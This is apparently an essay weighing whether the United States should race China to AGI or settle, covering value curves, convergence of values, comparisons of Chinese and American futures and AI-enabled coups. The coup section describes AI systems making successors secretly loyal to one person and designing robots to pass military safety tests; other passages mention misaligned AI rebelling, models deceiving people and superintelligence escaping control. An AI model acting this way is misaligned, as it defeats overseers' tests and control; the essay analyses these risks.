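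Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have concave value, so that people could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate instead of rebelling. An AI with linear value and an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it in exchange for cooperating, while one with sufficiently concave value would accept a modest wage. Forethought thinks concave value is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world, and the same may be true of governments. But few people have had a realistic chance of succeeding, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a state would act if it believed it had a 60% chance.

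Ordinary behaviour may also mislead us about a state's value curve. Forethought describes an AI whose value has a ceiling but rises very slowly towards it. This AI is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so over small sums it looks linear. Yet it would prefer a 51% chance of about $4 million to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. Similarly, a government that bargains over every island and every point of market share as if its value were linear might still be satisfied with half the galaxies.

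A ruler who wants supremacy has a curve that steepens instead, and one who wants territory for its own sake may have a linear curve. Among moral views, total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard linear view. Someone who cares about people's average wellbeing rather than their number gains much less from a second galaxy.

A view that puts a ceiling on value isn't necessarily concave in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the most natural ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. If it does, everything humanity could ever do would change the total only slightly, and a small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. A person with such a view should therefore treat the value of humanity's future as linear.

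To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can rank an option above one that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value. This is a serious problem for a theory of what is best for the universe. It matters much less for a government, because its citizens want a good future for themselves and their descendants, mostly regardless of what aliens do. Bounded value is therefore more plausible as an account of the national interest than of the good.

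### Curves that steepen near the top

Everything so far assumes that value rises in proportion to resources or more slowly. If a is instead 2, half the future is worth only a quarter of the whole. The American and Chinese break-even shares are then 0.79 and 0.46, which add up to 1.25, so no division satisfies both countries. With the odds used here, the bargaining range disappears when a reaches about 1.3.

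*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* applies the same kind of curve to two states that have a 40% and a 60% chance of winning a war. Each would lose a fifth of the total value by fighting. With square-root curves, they could agree on any deal that gave the weaker state between 4% and 84%. Linear value narrows the range to 20–60%. An exponent of 1.5 leaves only about 34–46%, and an exponent of 2 leaves no deal that both would accept. A mildly steepening curve can therefore leave a little room for a deal, but slight optimism on either side would remove it.

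Fearon doubts that many leaders have such curves, though he suggests Hitler as a possible exception. He compares a leader with such a curve to a compulsive gambler, who would accept a series of bets likely to destroy his own state and regime. This is reassuring about war, where the gambler usually ends up with less than he started with, but less so about AGI, because a leader who expected a decisive advantage would need to gamble only once.

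Moral views can also produce a steep curve. Suppose Americans score goods and bads separately, with a low ceiling on each, and China allows a trillionth of its half of the stars, or five billion star systems, to be used for something terrible. The bads would be close to their ceiling, and the future would hardly be better than extinction. Reducing China's share to 1% would barely help, because 100 million such systems would remain. On this view, nearly all the value comes from controlling the last small fraction of the stars, so sharing them is almost as bad as losing.

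This argument for racing also applies to an American victory, and few Americans would expect their own government to prevent almost every terrible thing across 10²² stars. If neither side's future could meet that standard, winning would be worth little too. The argument works only for someone who trusts their own side, but not the other, to be nearly flawless.

The form of the settlement matters too. In a simple model from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If there are five factors and each averages a half, the product averages about 0.03. If Washington and Beijing ran everything jointly and compromised on five such factors, so that Americans got 80% of what they wanted on each, the result would be worth 0.33 to Americans (0.8⁵). If the two governments instead divided the territory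 and Americans got all five right in their half, it would be worth 0.5 to them, even if value is only proportional to territory. People who think that a good future depends on getting many things right at once should therefore prefer separate spheres to joint control.

When no division works, the rivals could in principle agree to a lottery. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting. A draw that gave the United States a 70% chance of everything and China a 30% chance would be better for both than racing, even if a were 2, because it would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%. But the loser would be expected to give up the future because of a draw, and would probably go back to racing.

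### Uncertainty about the curve

Few citizens could say what exponent describes their values, and a government could reasonably be unsure too. One way to handle this uncertainty is to average each option's value across the possible curves, weighted by how likely each curve is. If the United States thinks linear value and the square-root curve are equally likely, and c is 0, an equal settlement is worth 0.57, slightly less than the 0.60 it expects from racing. It should settle only if it thinks the probability of linear value is less than about 36%.

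This method counts the difference between extinction and total victory as equally important on both curves. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that choice arbitrary. They ask us to imagine someone in the 1920s learning that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than astronomers had thought. Under this method, she would have to give linear views less than a billionth of their former weight in choices over the same familiar stakes, because the best possible future had grown. They find this absurd, and argue that more is at stake on the linear view under more plausible methods. If we count the linear view's stakes as ten times greater, a 6% credence in linear value is enough to favour racing.

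Their example shows how much the method matters. A cautious option gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, with 5% each for a near-best future and extinction. An ambitious one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They compare three views, one of which limits how good an outcome can be but not how bad. Under the simple averaging method, the cautious option is far better and the ambitious one is worse than extinction. A statistical method that equalises how widely values vary within each view puts the cautious option slightly ahead. A third method, which builds a common scale from outcomes that seem equally valuable under two views, makes the ambitious option much better. They draw no firm conclusion, and a government would be unwise to base its decision about whether to race on one of these methods.

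Unlike a single person with doubts, a government also represents millions of citizens, most of whom probably have concave value. The minority with linear value don't get extra votes for seeing more at stake. They can still ask for a settlement that leaves room for what they care about, perhaps by giving them a larger share of distant space, which other citizens hardly want.

In the model, linear value favours racing only when c is low, and this combination is less common than it looks. Most people who think that every additional galaxy matters as much as the last are impartial. If they expect Chinese rule to be as good as American rule, c is 1, and settling is worth 0.95 while racing is worth 0.80. To favour racing, they have to believe that Americans would do much better things with a galaxy than the Chinese, even after both had reflected for a very long time on what is worth doing.

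## Whether different societies' values would converge

How much Americans should value Chinese-controlled resources (c in the model) depends on whether the two peoples would want the same future after long reflection. They agree on much now, but that agreement might not last.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Almost everyone wants health, wealth and some control over their own life, whatever else they believe. Many moral disputes turn out to be about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could settle the disagreement.

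Optimists add that people have already come to agree on questions that once divided them. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is a comment in an online debate about which values should guide a superintelligence. Based on this past convergence and the similarity of human brains, it predicts a lot of agreement on whether slavery is wrong and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Disagreement about ice cream does no harm, since each person can choose their own.

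According to *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, some AI safety researchers conclude from this kind of reasoning that anyone who guided a superintelligence correctly would reach the same result, so it "shouldn't matter who does the job". On that view, a state that wants to claim the universe for itself has misunderstood the task.

AI could also make people better at reflecting. Nick Bostrom has compared the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because he thinks they can barely do philosophy at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years, from many starting points. Wealth might help too, because what people want for themselves tends to level off. Someone who cares even slightly about doing good might spend nearly everything on it once they were rich enough.

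Moorhouse and MacAskill give these arguments only a little weight. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This comparison somewhat understates their generosity, because they reinvest most of their income, and their giving may be 20–50% of what they actually spend. Selfish wants also don't have to level off. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them.

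### What four decades of surveys show

Surveys can partly test the argument from moral progress. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981, with a new representative sample of adults in each wave. Its results seem to show convergence on the values of rich democracies. They suggest that as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge work, people's values shift from traditional to secular, and their concerns shift from survival to self-expression.

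However, Forethought also cites a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev that found values diverging worldwide. They used the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries surveyed in at least two waves of the survey, and 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves up to 2022. For each question, they measured how far apart the countries' average answers were. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as important. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

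Economic growth did not close these gaps. Output per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over roughly that period, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap widened by half, yet Hong Kong had almost reached Canada's level of twenty years earlier. Both this case and that of Pakistan and Australia count as divergence in a measure of spread, but Hong Kong may be following Canada slowly, whereas Pakistan and Australia moved in opposite directions on obedience.

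The trend has also slowed. On the questions with the greatest divergence, most of the increase came in the first five waves, and a fixed group of 33 countries showed no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries grew more alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not vetted the study and that the choice of questions could affect such results. The survey's eighth wave, dated 2024–2026, should show whether the slowdown has continued.

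People give these answers in an interview, without long reflection, so the surveys are weak evidence about what values people would hold after reflection. But they do give some reason to doubt that trade and prosperity alone will bring agreement.

Where values have converged, better reasoning may not be the cause. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the Industrial Revolution had happened in China. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit post-industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Pressure to conform explains some cases. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of.

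Much past progress also came about because mistreated people demanded it. Chickens, of which humans kill some 200 million a day, can't demand better treatment, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. If the largest moral questions of the future concern beings like these, past progress is little evidence of whether different societies would answer them the same way.

### How reflection could drive people apart

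People with different values may agree about health and wealth only because they can do so little with them. Suppose one person values only pleasure and another values people getting what they want. Today both support the same hospitals. With far better technology, the first might turn people into uniformly blissful beings who want almost nothing, which the second would see as a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that agreement will break down in this way as people become able to pursue exactly what they value.

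In a footnote, they model reflection as a random walk on a plane, in which each person's views keep moving in unpredictable directions. The average distance between two people who start with the same views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection leaves them twice as far apart.

In the same model, the original gap between rival countries persists, but after enough reflection it is small compared with the gap between any two individuals. Suppose two Americans start at the same point and a Chinese person starts ten steps away. When the Americans are typically five steps from each other, each is about 11 steps from the Chinese person. When they are 100 steps apart, each is about 100.5 steps from the Chinese person. (These are root-mean-square distances.)

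Real reflection may not be random. Mathematicians with different hunches come to accept the same proofs because something other than their hunches constrains them. A culture might also keep steering its members in one direction by shaping what they read and whom they trust. The model therefore shows what happens if nothing guides reflection, but not whether anything guides it in practice.

### Moral realism and antirealism

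Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, and antirealists deny this. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) treats the two positions as ends of a range of predictions. At the realist end, people with very different values come to hold similar ones as they understand the world better. At the antirealist end, small differences in people's starting values, or in how they revise them, lead to very different values. This framing is useful because a reader who finds the idea of moral facts confusing can still ask whether values would converge.

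If moral realism is true, people are more likely to come to share moral beliefs. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the moral truth, if there is one, would strike most people as weird or even alien, and that many would not act on it. Some philosophers, called internalists, think believing an act is wrong gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people might choose not to find out what is wrong, as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can hold the belief without any such motive, so a whole society could agree about what is right and do something else. An adviser who had thought for a million years might have as much trouble persuading a president as the president would have explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

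Antirealism removes the gap between morality and motivation, but it also removes the main reason to expect agreement. On the simplest version, an outcome is better for me if and only if I prefer it, and people prefer different things. A more sophisticated version appeals to what I would prefer after ideal reflection. For two people's values to converge, their reflective preferences would have to agree on a great deal. Even if both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are much too weak to settle this. They compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of "an astronomical haystack".

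Some readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill replied that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, especially people similar to the readers' present selves. That would make agreement easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The comparison seems too dismissive, because many adults care about letting others live as they choose, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that nobody can be sure the preference would survive such a large personal change.

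In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls strong convergence among humans a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. In an earlier essay, he questioned whether even one person has a single set of ideal values. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose perfect world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe may have understood something wonderful or gone wrong, and more information can't settle which, because he already has all of it.

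The result of reflection may also depend on the order in which a person reads books or has experiences. Choosing the best way to reflect by asking what one's ideal self would choose is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Carlsmith concludes that his possible selves can advise him, but that he still has to choose among them.

If Carlsmith is right, there may be no fact about what "the Chinese people" or Americans would want after reflection. A government then could not justify racing as a way to protect its citizens' ideal values. It could still appeal to limits on what people would want. Carlsmith expects almost none of his plausible ideal selves to want to torture cats or spend their resources on eating bricks. Most people might likewise reject the same terrible futures after reflection, even if they never agreed on the best one.

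### Three scenarios

Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish three possibilities, all of which assume good conditions for reflection. With no convergence, beings who start with different preferences almost never end up with the same values. With human-only convergence, people generally come to agree with one another, but not with AIs or aliens. With broad convergence, a fairly large fraction of humans, AIs and aliens reach the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention variants of human-only convergence in which a smaller group agrees, such as the followers of one religion or the citizens of one country.

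They find human-only convergence the least plausible view, though it is popular. They rely on their earlier claim that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Something would have to guide different people very precisely for them all to aim for that range. It might be something in the world, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or something about good experiences that makes whoever has them see that they are good. AIs and aliens could then respond to it too, and convergence would be broad. If nothing in the world guides people, human-only convergence requires their common humanity to guide them by itself, and it isn't precise enough.

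A national version also has to assume that American culture would bring Americans to the target even though human nature could not bring humanity there, and that Chinese culture would not do the same for the Chinese.

The argument is weaker for people who don't think a good future is a narrow target. Someone with an easygoing view, who would be happy with any free and prosperous society, doesn't need others to agree with her about the ideal use of a galaxy. Sharing a culture with the people who shape the future might be enough to get the kind of future she wants, while a different culture might not produce it. National convergence is therefore more plausible for ordinary political values than for the values about cosmic resources that make the stakes enormous when value is linear. But people with easygoing views usually treat value as concave, so they have less reason to gamble for the whole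 future.

The deepest disagreements also may not follow national borders. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human, a view he calls "humanity forever", with people who think that a great future would be radically different and might belong to other kinds of beings. An American who holds the "humanity forever" view may have more in common on this question with a Chinese person who shares it than with many researchers in California.

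### What the case for dominance needs

People who want their country to control the future often assume something like national convergence. They expect their own society to work out what is good, given time, and the rival's to fail. A small change to the model shows that its results depend heavily on this assumption.

In the model so far, resources in American hands are worth their full value to every American. Let h be the fraction of that value that a particular American would get, given that other Americans may end up with different values from hers. If value is linear, racing is worth ph + qc to her, and settling is worth (1 − t)(sh + (1 − s)c). With the same odds as before and an equal split, settling is better whenever c is more than about 45% of h.

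The choice therefore depends on how c compares with h, not on how large either is. If convergence is broad, both are close to 1 and settling is better. If there is no convergence, both may be tiny. If both are 0.01, for example, racing is worth 0.008 and settling 0.0095, so settling is still better. Racing looks better under national convergence, where Americans would agree with one another but the Chinese would not agree with them.

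A defender of racing can reply that c and h may differ even when both are small. If an American would get 1% of the possible value from other Americans and 0.2% from the Chinese, racing is again the better gamble. Under the random-walk model, this difference would shrink as people reflected, but it could persist if a culture kept guiding its members. Nobody knows which would happen. Even if the difference persisted, she would be accepting a much higher risk of catastrophe for a future that gave her about a hundredth of what she wanted. MacAskill expects that, without convergence, his own considered values would probably be closer to today's common sense, and people with common-sense values have less reason to take that gamble.

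Another argument for seeking power is that if nobody else will come to share a person's values, the future will be good by her standards only if she controls it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with the example of someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. By her own standards, this improves the future by only about one ten-millionth of what it would be worth if she had all the power. If values converge broadly, she could probably achieve more by helping humanity survive and flourish.

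They admit in a footnote that this answer fails for anyone who is "already extremely powerful". The United States and China fit that description. But a state is made up of people, and if their values don't converge, a national victory mainly benefits whoever rules afterwards and does little for most of them. The lack of convergence therefore gives citizens little reason to want their country to dominate the world, though it may give a would-be dictator a reason to seize power.

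Carlsmith argues that if even small differences in values would ruin the future, a person should distrust other people in her own country as well as foreigners. She should also distrust herself next year, because a book or a love affair might change her values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't believe small differences would be that harmful. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than an AI that filled it with paperclips. An American who trusts Americans but not the Chinese has to explain why differences in values would be disastrous between the two countries but harmless within her own.

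Carlsmith suggests treating the problem as one of power more than of values. People have never shared a single set of values, and they manage to live together partly because nobody has enough power to impose theirs on everyone. This favours a settlement, though he warns that a balance of power isn't enough. People with good values also need enough strength to defend them, so a state that settles still has to remain strong.

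China could also make the argument from national convergence for itself. If there are moral truths, the two countries can't both be right that only their own people would discover them. If there are none, each can be right that its victory would be better by its own people's standards. They would then have a real conflict, but neither could claim to be racing for the good of the world.

A better argument for dominance is that the two societies' values would broadly converge, but one of the two governments would prevent it. People who would agree after free reflection will never reach that agreement if their rulers forbid such reflection, or if an early decision has closed off the best futures. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* therefore proposes that developers try to build AI that helps humanity govern itself reflectively, an aim that either country could pursue.

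Suppose that a future is worth its full value if people are free to reflect and nothing if they are not, and that an American-led future has a 50% chance of allowing this freedom. If a Chinese-led future has a 20% chance, racing is worth 0.34 and an equal settlement 0.33, so racing is slightly better. If the Chinese chance is 30%, settling is better, at 0.38 to 0.36. With these odds, Americans should prefer racing only if they think their own country is more than about 2.2 times as likely as China to let people reflect and act on their conclusions. That depends on how each government would treat dissent and whether it would let later generations change course, which surveys of citizens' beliefs can't establish.

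## How much worse a rival power's future would be

How Washington and Beijing treat people today is only a rough guide to what either would do with lasting power. Either country's victory could lead to many futures, some good and some terrible, so we have to compare two overlapping ranges of outcomes.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives rough odds for one bad outcome, extreme concentration of power, which it defines as fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources. Its two authors both put the chance at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage. If the United States gains one, one author estimates 7–22%, depending on when AI takes off, and the other 10–20%.

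Suppose a Chinese-led future has a 50% chance of ending with a tiny group in charge, and an American-led future has a 10% chance. If we pick one future of each kind at random, there is a 45% chance that only the Chinese-led one ends this way, a 5% chance that only the American-led one does, and a 50% chance that the two are alike in this respect. So American-led futures can be clearly better on average even if, in many cases, they are no better than Chinese-led ones.

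### Two attempts at the whole comparison

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Delaney (2025) asks whether he has better reasons than his American friendships to support the United States over the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He assumes that dominance in AI could bring control of the galaxies. He considers how well people would live, whether their morals would keep improving, and how a Chinese lead would affect the risks of misaligned AI and war. His outlook is fairly utilitarian, so he values democracy, diversity and human rights only for their effects on welfare. He says that valuing them for their own sake would make China look considerably worse. He is fairly confident that an American lead would be better, but quite unsure by how much.

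An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 concludes instead that a Chinese victory wouldn't be much worse than an American one. Its writer, a citizen of an American ally, had always assumed that the United States should win but is now ambivalent, and expects China to lose the race. The writer considers which country is more willing to slow down, which would stop a rogue AI, which builds and uses its models more responsibly, and which would share the wealth. The writer also takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligence is much more likely to escape control than to obey anyone.

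The two disagree partly because they emphasise different dangers. Delaney focuses mostly on what a government would do with an AI that obeyed it, while the June essay gives more space to which government would keep control of its AI.

### Citizens and minorities

China's government closely polices what people say and do, and it persecutes Uyghurs and Tibetans. Delaney thinks these wrongs matter less to the far future than they seem to, because nearly everyone in a future run by the Chinese Communist Party would probably be culturally Han Chinese. The state would have assimilated minorities, perhaps brutally, or given them little part in settling space, so persecution would affect a tiny share of trillions of people. That follows if we only add up welfare, but many would consider the disappearance of a people one of the worst things about such a future rather than the end of a problem.

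Delaney also suspects that repression would ease. Rulers who know that nobody can overthrow them have less to fear from protest, and tiny drones could stop violence without anyone policing thought. But he notes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. A superintelligence might also plan production well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that ended in famine. Overall, he tentatively expects the average person to live fairly well.

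Scott Alexander makes a bolder version of this argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He says that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a technological singularity (an explosion of progress that compresses millennia of advances into a few years). He adds that there would be so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let people enjoy it. He thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all pass that test.

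Some repression comes from fear, but rulers also punish people because they think the victims deserve it, and becoming secure or rich doesn't remove that motive. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical movements and governments. It also sorts the deaths by type of regime, and attributes 60% to totalitarian states, 30% to other authoritarian states and less than 3% to democracies. Its authors say they aren't historians and are unsure of many classifications. Today's Chinese leadership looks more pragmatic than fanatical. The Communist Party gave up central planning after Mao, and it dropped zero-Covid when the policy became too damaging.

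Ordinary people can have frightening wishes too. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, commented on Delaney's essay that the belief that some people deserve eternal torment is more common in the West. He said he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, although his family had suffered under the party. The fanaticism study surveyed 1,084 people and counted those who agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" as how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. They made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

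Dai replied that Chinese participants seemed to have answered less carefully. One of the researchers pointed out that random clicking would rarely produce that combination of answers. Even if the difference is real, it would make a Chinese-led future worse only if people with such views, or leaders who shared them, got to decide.

### Openness to moral change

Delaney's main argument for the United States is that the best futures may depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet. He thinks that growing concern for peasants, women, minorities and animals came mostly from the West and reached China later, if at all. He also thinks liberal democracies seem better at taking strange new ideas seriously. A future run by the Chinese Communist Party might therefore be pleasant for most people and still miss nearly everything of value.

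Delaney's evidence is thin. He cites a ranking of 24 countries in which Chinese people give the lowest share of GDP to charity, 0.03%, and Americans give 1.44%, but he puts little weight on it. One reader explained that many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere. When another reader asked for a source for his claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, Delaney admitted that it was "vibes-based". Mohism, a Chinese school of thought much like utilitarianism, also existed more than two thousand years before Jeremy Bentham.

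Taiwan is better evidence because it shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic. Delaney therefore blames the party's system of government more than Chinese values. A comment in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion, cites a 2011 study by Christian Welzel that supports Delaney's view. In data from 87 countries, the gap between Asia and the West in support for personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression disappeared once Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge.

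If the problem is China's government, it may be temporary. Another of Delaney's readers objected that he treats the party's present outlook as permanent, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in a century. Delaney answered that superintelligence could let rulers lock in their values. The size of the gap then depends on when that becomes possible. The views of Xi and the people around him matter a great deal if it happens within a few years, but over decades both China and the United States could come to have very different leaders.

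Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also commented on the essay, suggested asking how each country's leaders would work out what they want, for example whether they would use AI to become wiser. Delaney replied that superhumanly wise advice might be enough. But leaders can ignore advice, and outsiders can't easily predict which ones would listen.

### Foreigners and the sharing of wealth

Most people are neither American nor Chinese. In the LessWrong discussion, a person from neither country asks why they should expect better treatment from an American AGI than from a Chinese one. Some people reply that America's founding ideals apply to everyone and that many Americans have roots abroad. A less reassuring reply is that an American AI might think democracy is right for everyone, while a Chinese one might think Confucian ideas suit China and foreigners can live as they like if they don't threaten it.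 Universal ideals could bring foreigners equal rights or lead the winner to impose one system on the whole world.

Foreigners have reasons in the historical record to be cautious about both the United States and China. In 1965 and 1966 the United States backed the Indonesian army while the army and its allies killed at least half a million people. China has imprisoned democrats in Hong Kong and threatens Taiwan. The June essay cites a Gallup poll in which more people worldwide disapproved than approved of each country's leadership.

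The case that China would share wealth is stronger than many Americans suppose. Its ruling party calls itself communist, and Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity". The June writer thinks that wealth from an American superintelligence would go mainly to an oligarchy, because the United States already shares its wealth so unequally. But Xi also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and Delaney worries that a state will neglect people whose work it no longer needs unless they keep some political power. He would be more surprised if the United States abandoned its people than if China did. The danger exists in both countries, because a government that gets its revenue from AI companies, as some governments do from oil, depends less on its citizens' earnings and has less reason to care whether they prosper.

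### Care over AI safety

Delaney expects a Chinese lead to make losing control of AI more likely. Fewer people in China work on preventing it. The United States is also ahead today, so a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries rushing. He concedes that a state-run Chinese project might reduce competition between Chinese companies and leave more time for safety, but he thinks the effect is weak. He can't tell which country's lead would carry less risk of war.

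The June essay argues that the Chinese Communist Party's desire for power could make it careful. A party that tolerates no rival should see a superintelligence as a rival, so people who think the worst of the party's motives have the most reason to trust it to be careful with superintelligence. The writer adds that China has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies want to replace with AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

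These facts show that China has priorities besides speed, but not that it would stop a dangerous project. Refusing American chips helps Chinese chipmakers, and the court rulings protect jobs. The essay itself mentions Chernobyl, where Soviet officials had reasons to hide bad news. A Chinese engineer who found a dangerous model might safely tell superiors but not the public, so the outcome would depend on whether those superiors listened. In one encouraging anecdote, a reader of Delaney's essay reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met a member of China's Politburo and found him very serious about the danger of an AI takeover.

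The June writer found no evidence that training models to censor themselves makes them good liars, as some people fear. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived people in 14.5% of cases, while two of OpenAI's open models did so in 47% and 59%. But the comparison measured how often the models lied, not how well, and skill at lying would matter more if a model had goals of its own.

The model of racing and settling already includes loss of control as a catastrophe with its own probability. If Chinese carelessness about safety raises that probability, a race is more likely to end badly, but a future that China controls is no worse. Counting the carelessness against both the race and that future exaggerates the case for keeping China behind.

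### Whether the winner would stay a democracy

An American victory protects democracy only if the United States stays democratic. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why it might not. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all. AI could also give a few people exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design.

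Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced its engineers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the army buys robots that these systems designed, and the robots pass the army's safety tests because the systems designed them to. A president could act more openly, buying military robots during a crisis and having them follow both the law and his orders, with no rule for when the two conflict. He might not need many, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

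There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in established democracies. Tom Davidson, in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. If one happened in a country with a decisive advantage, the plotters could rule the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that nearly all global power could pass to one country, one company or even one person.

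It might also happen without a coup. In an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought fears that elections could continue but stop mattering, because a small group with vast AI workforces could get around checks and balances designed for human speeds. Some of the tools already exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found authoritarian features in democracies as well as autocracies. Military and security agencies often ran centralised systems without formal oversight. Where many organisations shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible.

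American democracy has also weakened recently. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that scores the world's political systems, says in its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) that the United States is not a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. In one year, the country's liberal democracy score fell by 24% and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. The report also describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. But V-Dem still counts the country as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, notes. Americans can therefore replace their government, which Chinese citizens can't do. V-Dem also lists Brazil and Poland among the countries now becoming more democratic, so the American decline may be reversible.

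How a country wins affects what kind of country it becomes. Military competition encourages governments to deploy autonomous weapons before testing them properly, and a single national project gives a few officials control of the most powerful systems. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless other dangers require it. If the United States won by giving its president sole command of superintelligence, it would have given up much of what made its victory seem preferable to a rival's.

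To see how much this risk matters in the model, suppose that a future ruled by fewer than 20 people is worth nothing, and that Chinese-led and American-led futures are otherwise equally good. If the risk is 50% for China and 10% for the United States, Chinese control is worth 56% as much as American control (0.5/0.9). If the American risk is 22%, it is worth 64% as much. With the odds used earlier, linear value and an equal split, settling is better whenever Chinese control is worth more than about 45% as much as American control. So a large difference in the risk of rule by so few people isn't enough by itself to justify racing. But racing would be slightly better if other differences reduced the value of Chinese control by a further 20–30%, and the moral stagnation Delaney worries about could easily do that.

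### How large the gap could be

The best argument for a large gap is that the United States would have to lose several protections before it reached the point where China would start. Someone who wanted absolute power there would have to defeat courts, Congress, state governments and a free press. In China, power already belongs to a small group, which could use AI to enforce loyalty more thoroughly than human officials can. Both countries will make mistakes with a technology this new, and a country whose people can criticise and remove their leaders is more likely to correct its mistakes. Over a very long future, even a modest advantage in doing so could be worth a lot.

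The best argument for a small gap is that neither government would be much like it is now after superintelligence. Nobody designed the American constitution or Chinese Marxism for beings that could rebuild the solar system. If citizens have lost all power, a benevolent ruler in Beijing might allow similar freedoms to one in Washington, and a cruel ruler in either place could do unlimited harm. Alexander concludes that who rules matters too little to justify risking humanity's survival, but he admits that this depends heavily on the ruler not being a sadist. It also depends on the ruler being content to let people live as they like, and few ideologues are content to do that.

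The argument for a large gap seems stronger for the next few decades, when institutions will still shape who gets control of AI. It is weaker for the period after someone gains complete control, because that person's character may then matter more than the country's. Even with a large gap, racing could be a mistake if the race did more harm than a Chinese victory would.

Suppose an American tries to persuade an open-minded Chinese software engineer that the United States should reach AGI first. She might reply that her village had no electricity when she was a child, that her government has since made the country far richer, and that the United States was built on land taken from its native peoples. The American could answer that China's growth took off only after the party abandoned policies that had kept people poor, and that Taiwan and South Korea also grew quickly and became democracies.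 He might add that her government once limited how many children families could have, and that she can't vote it out.

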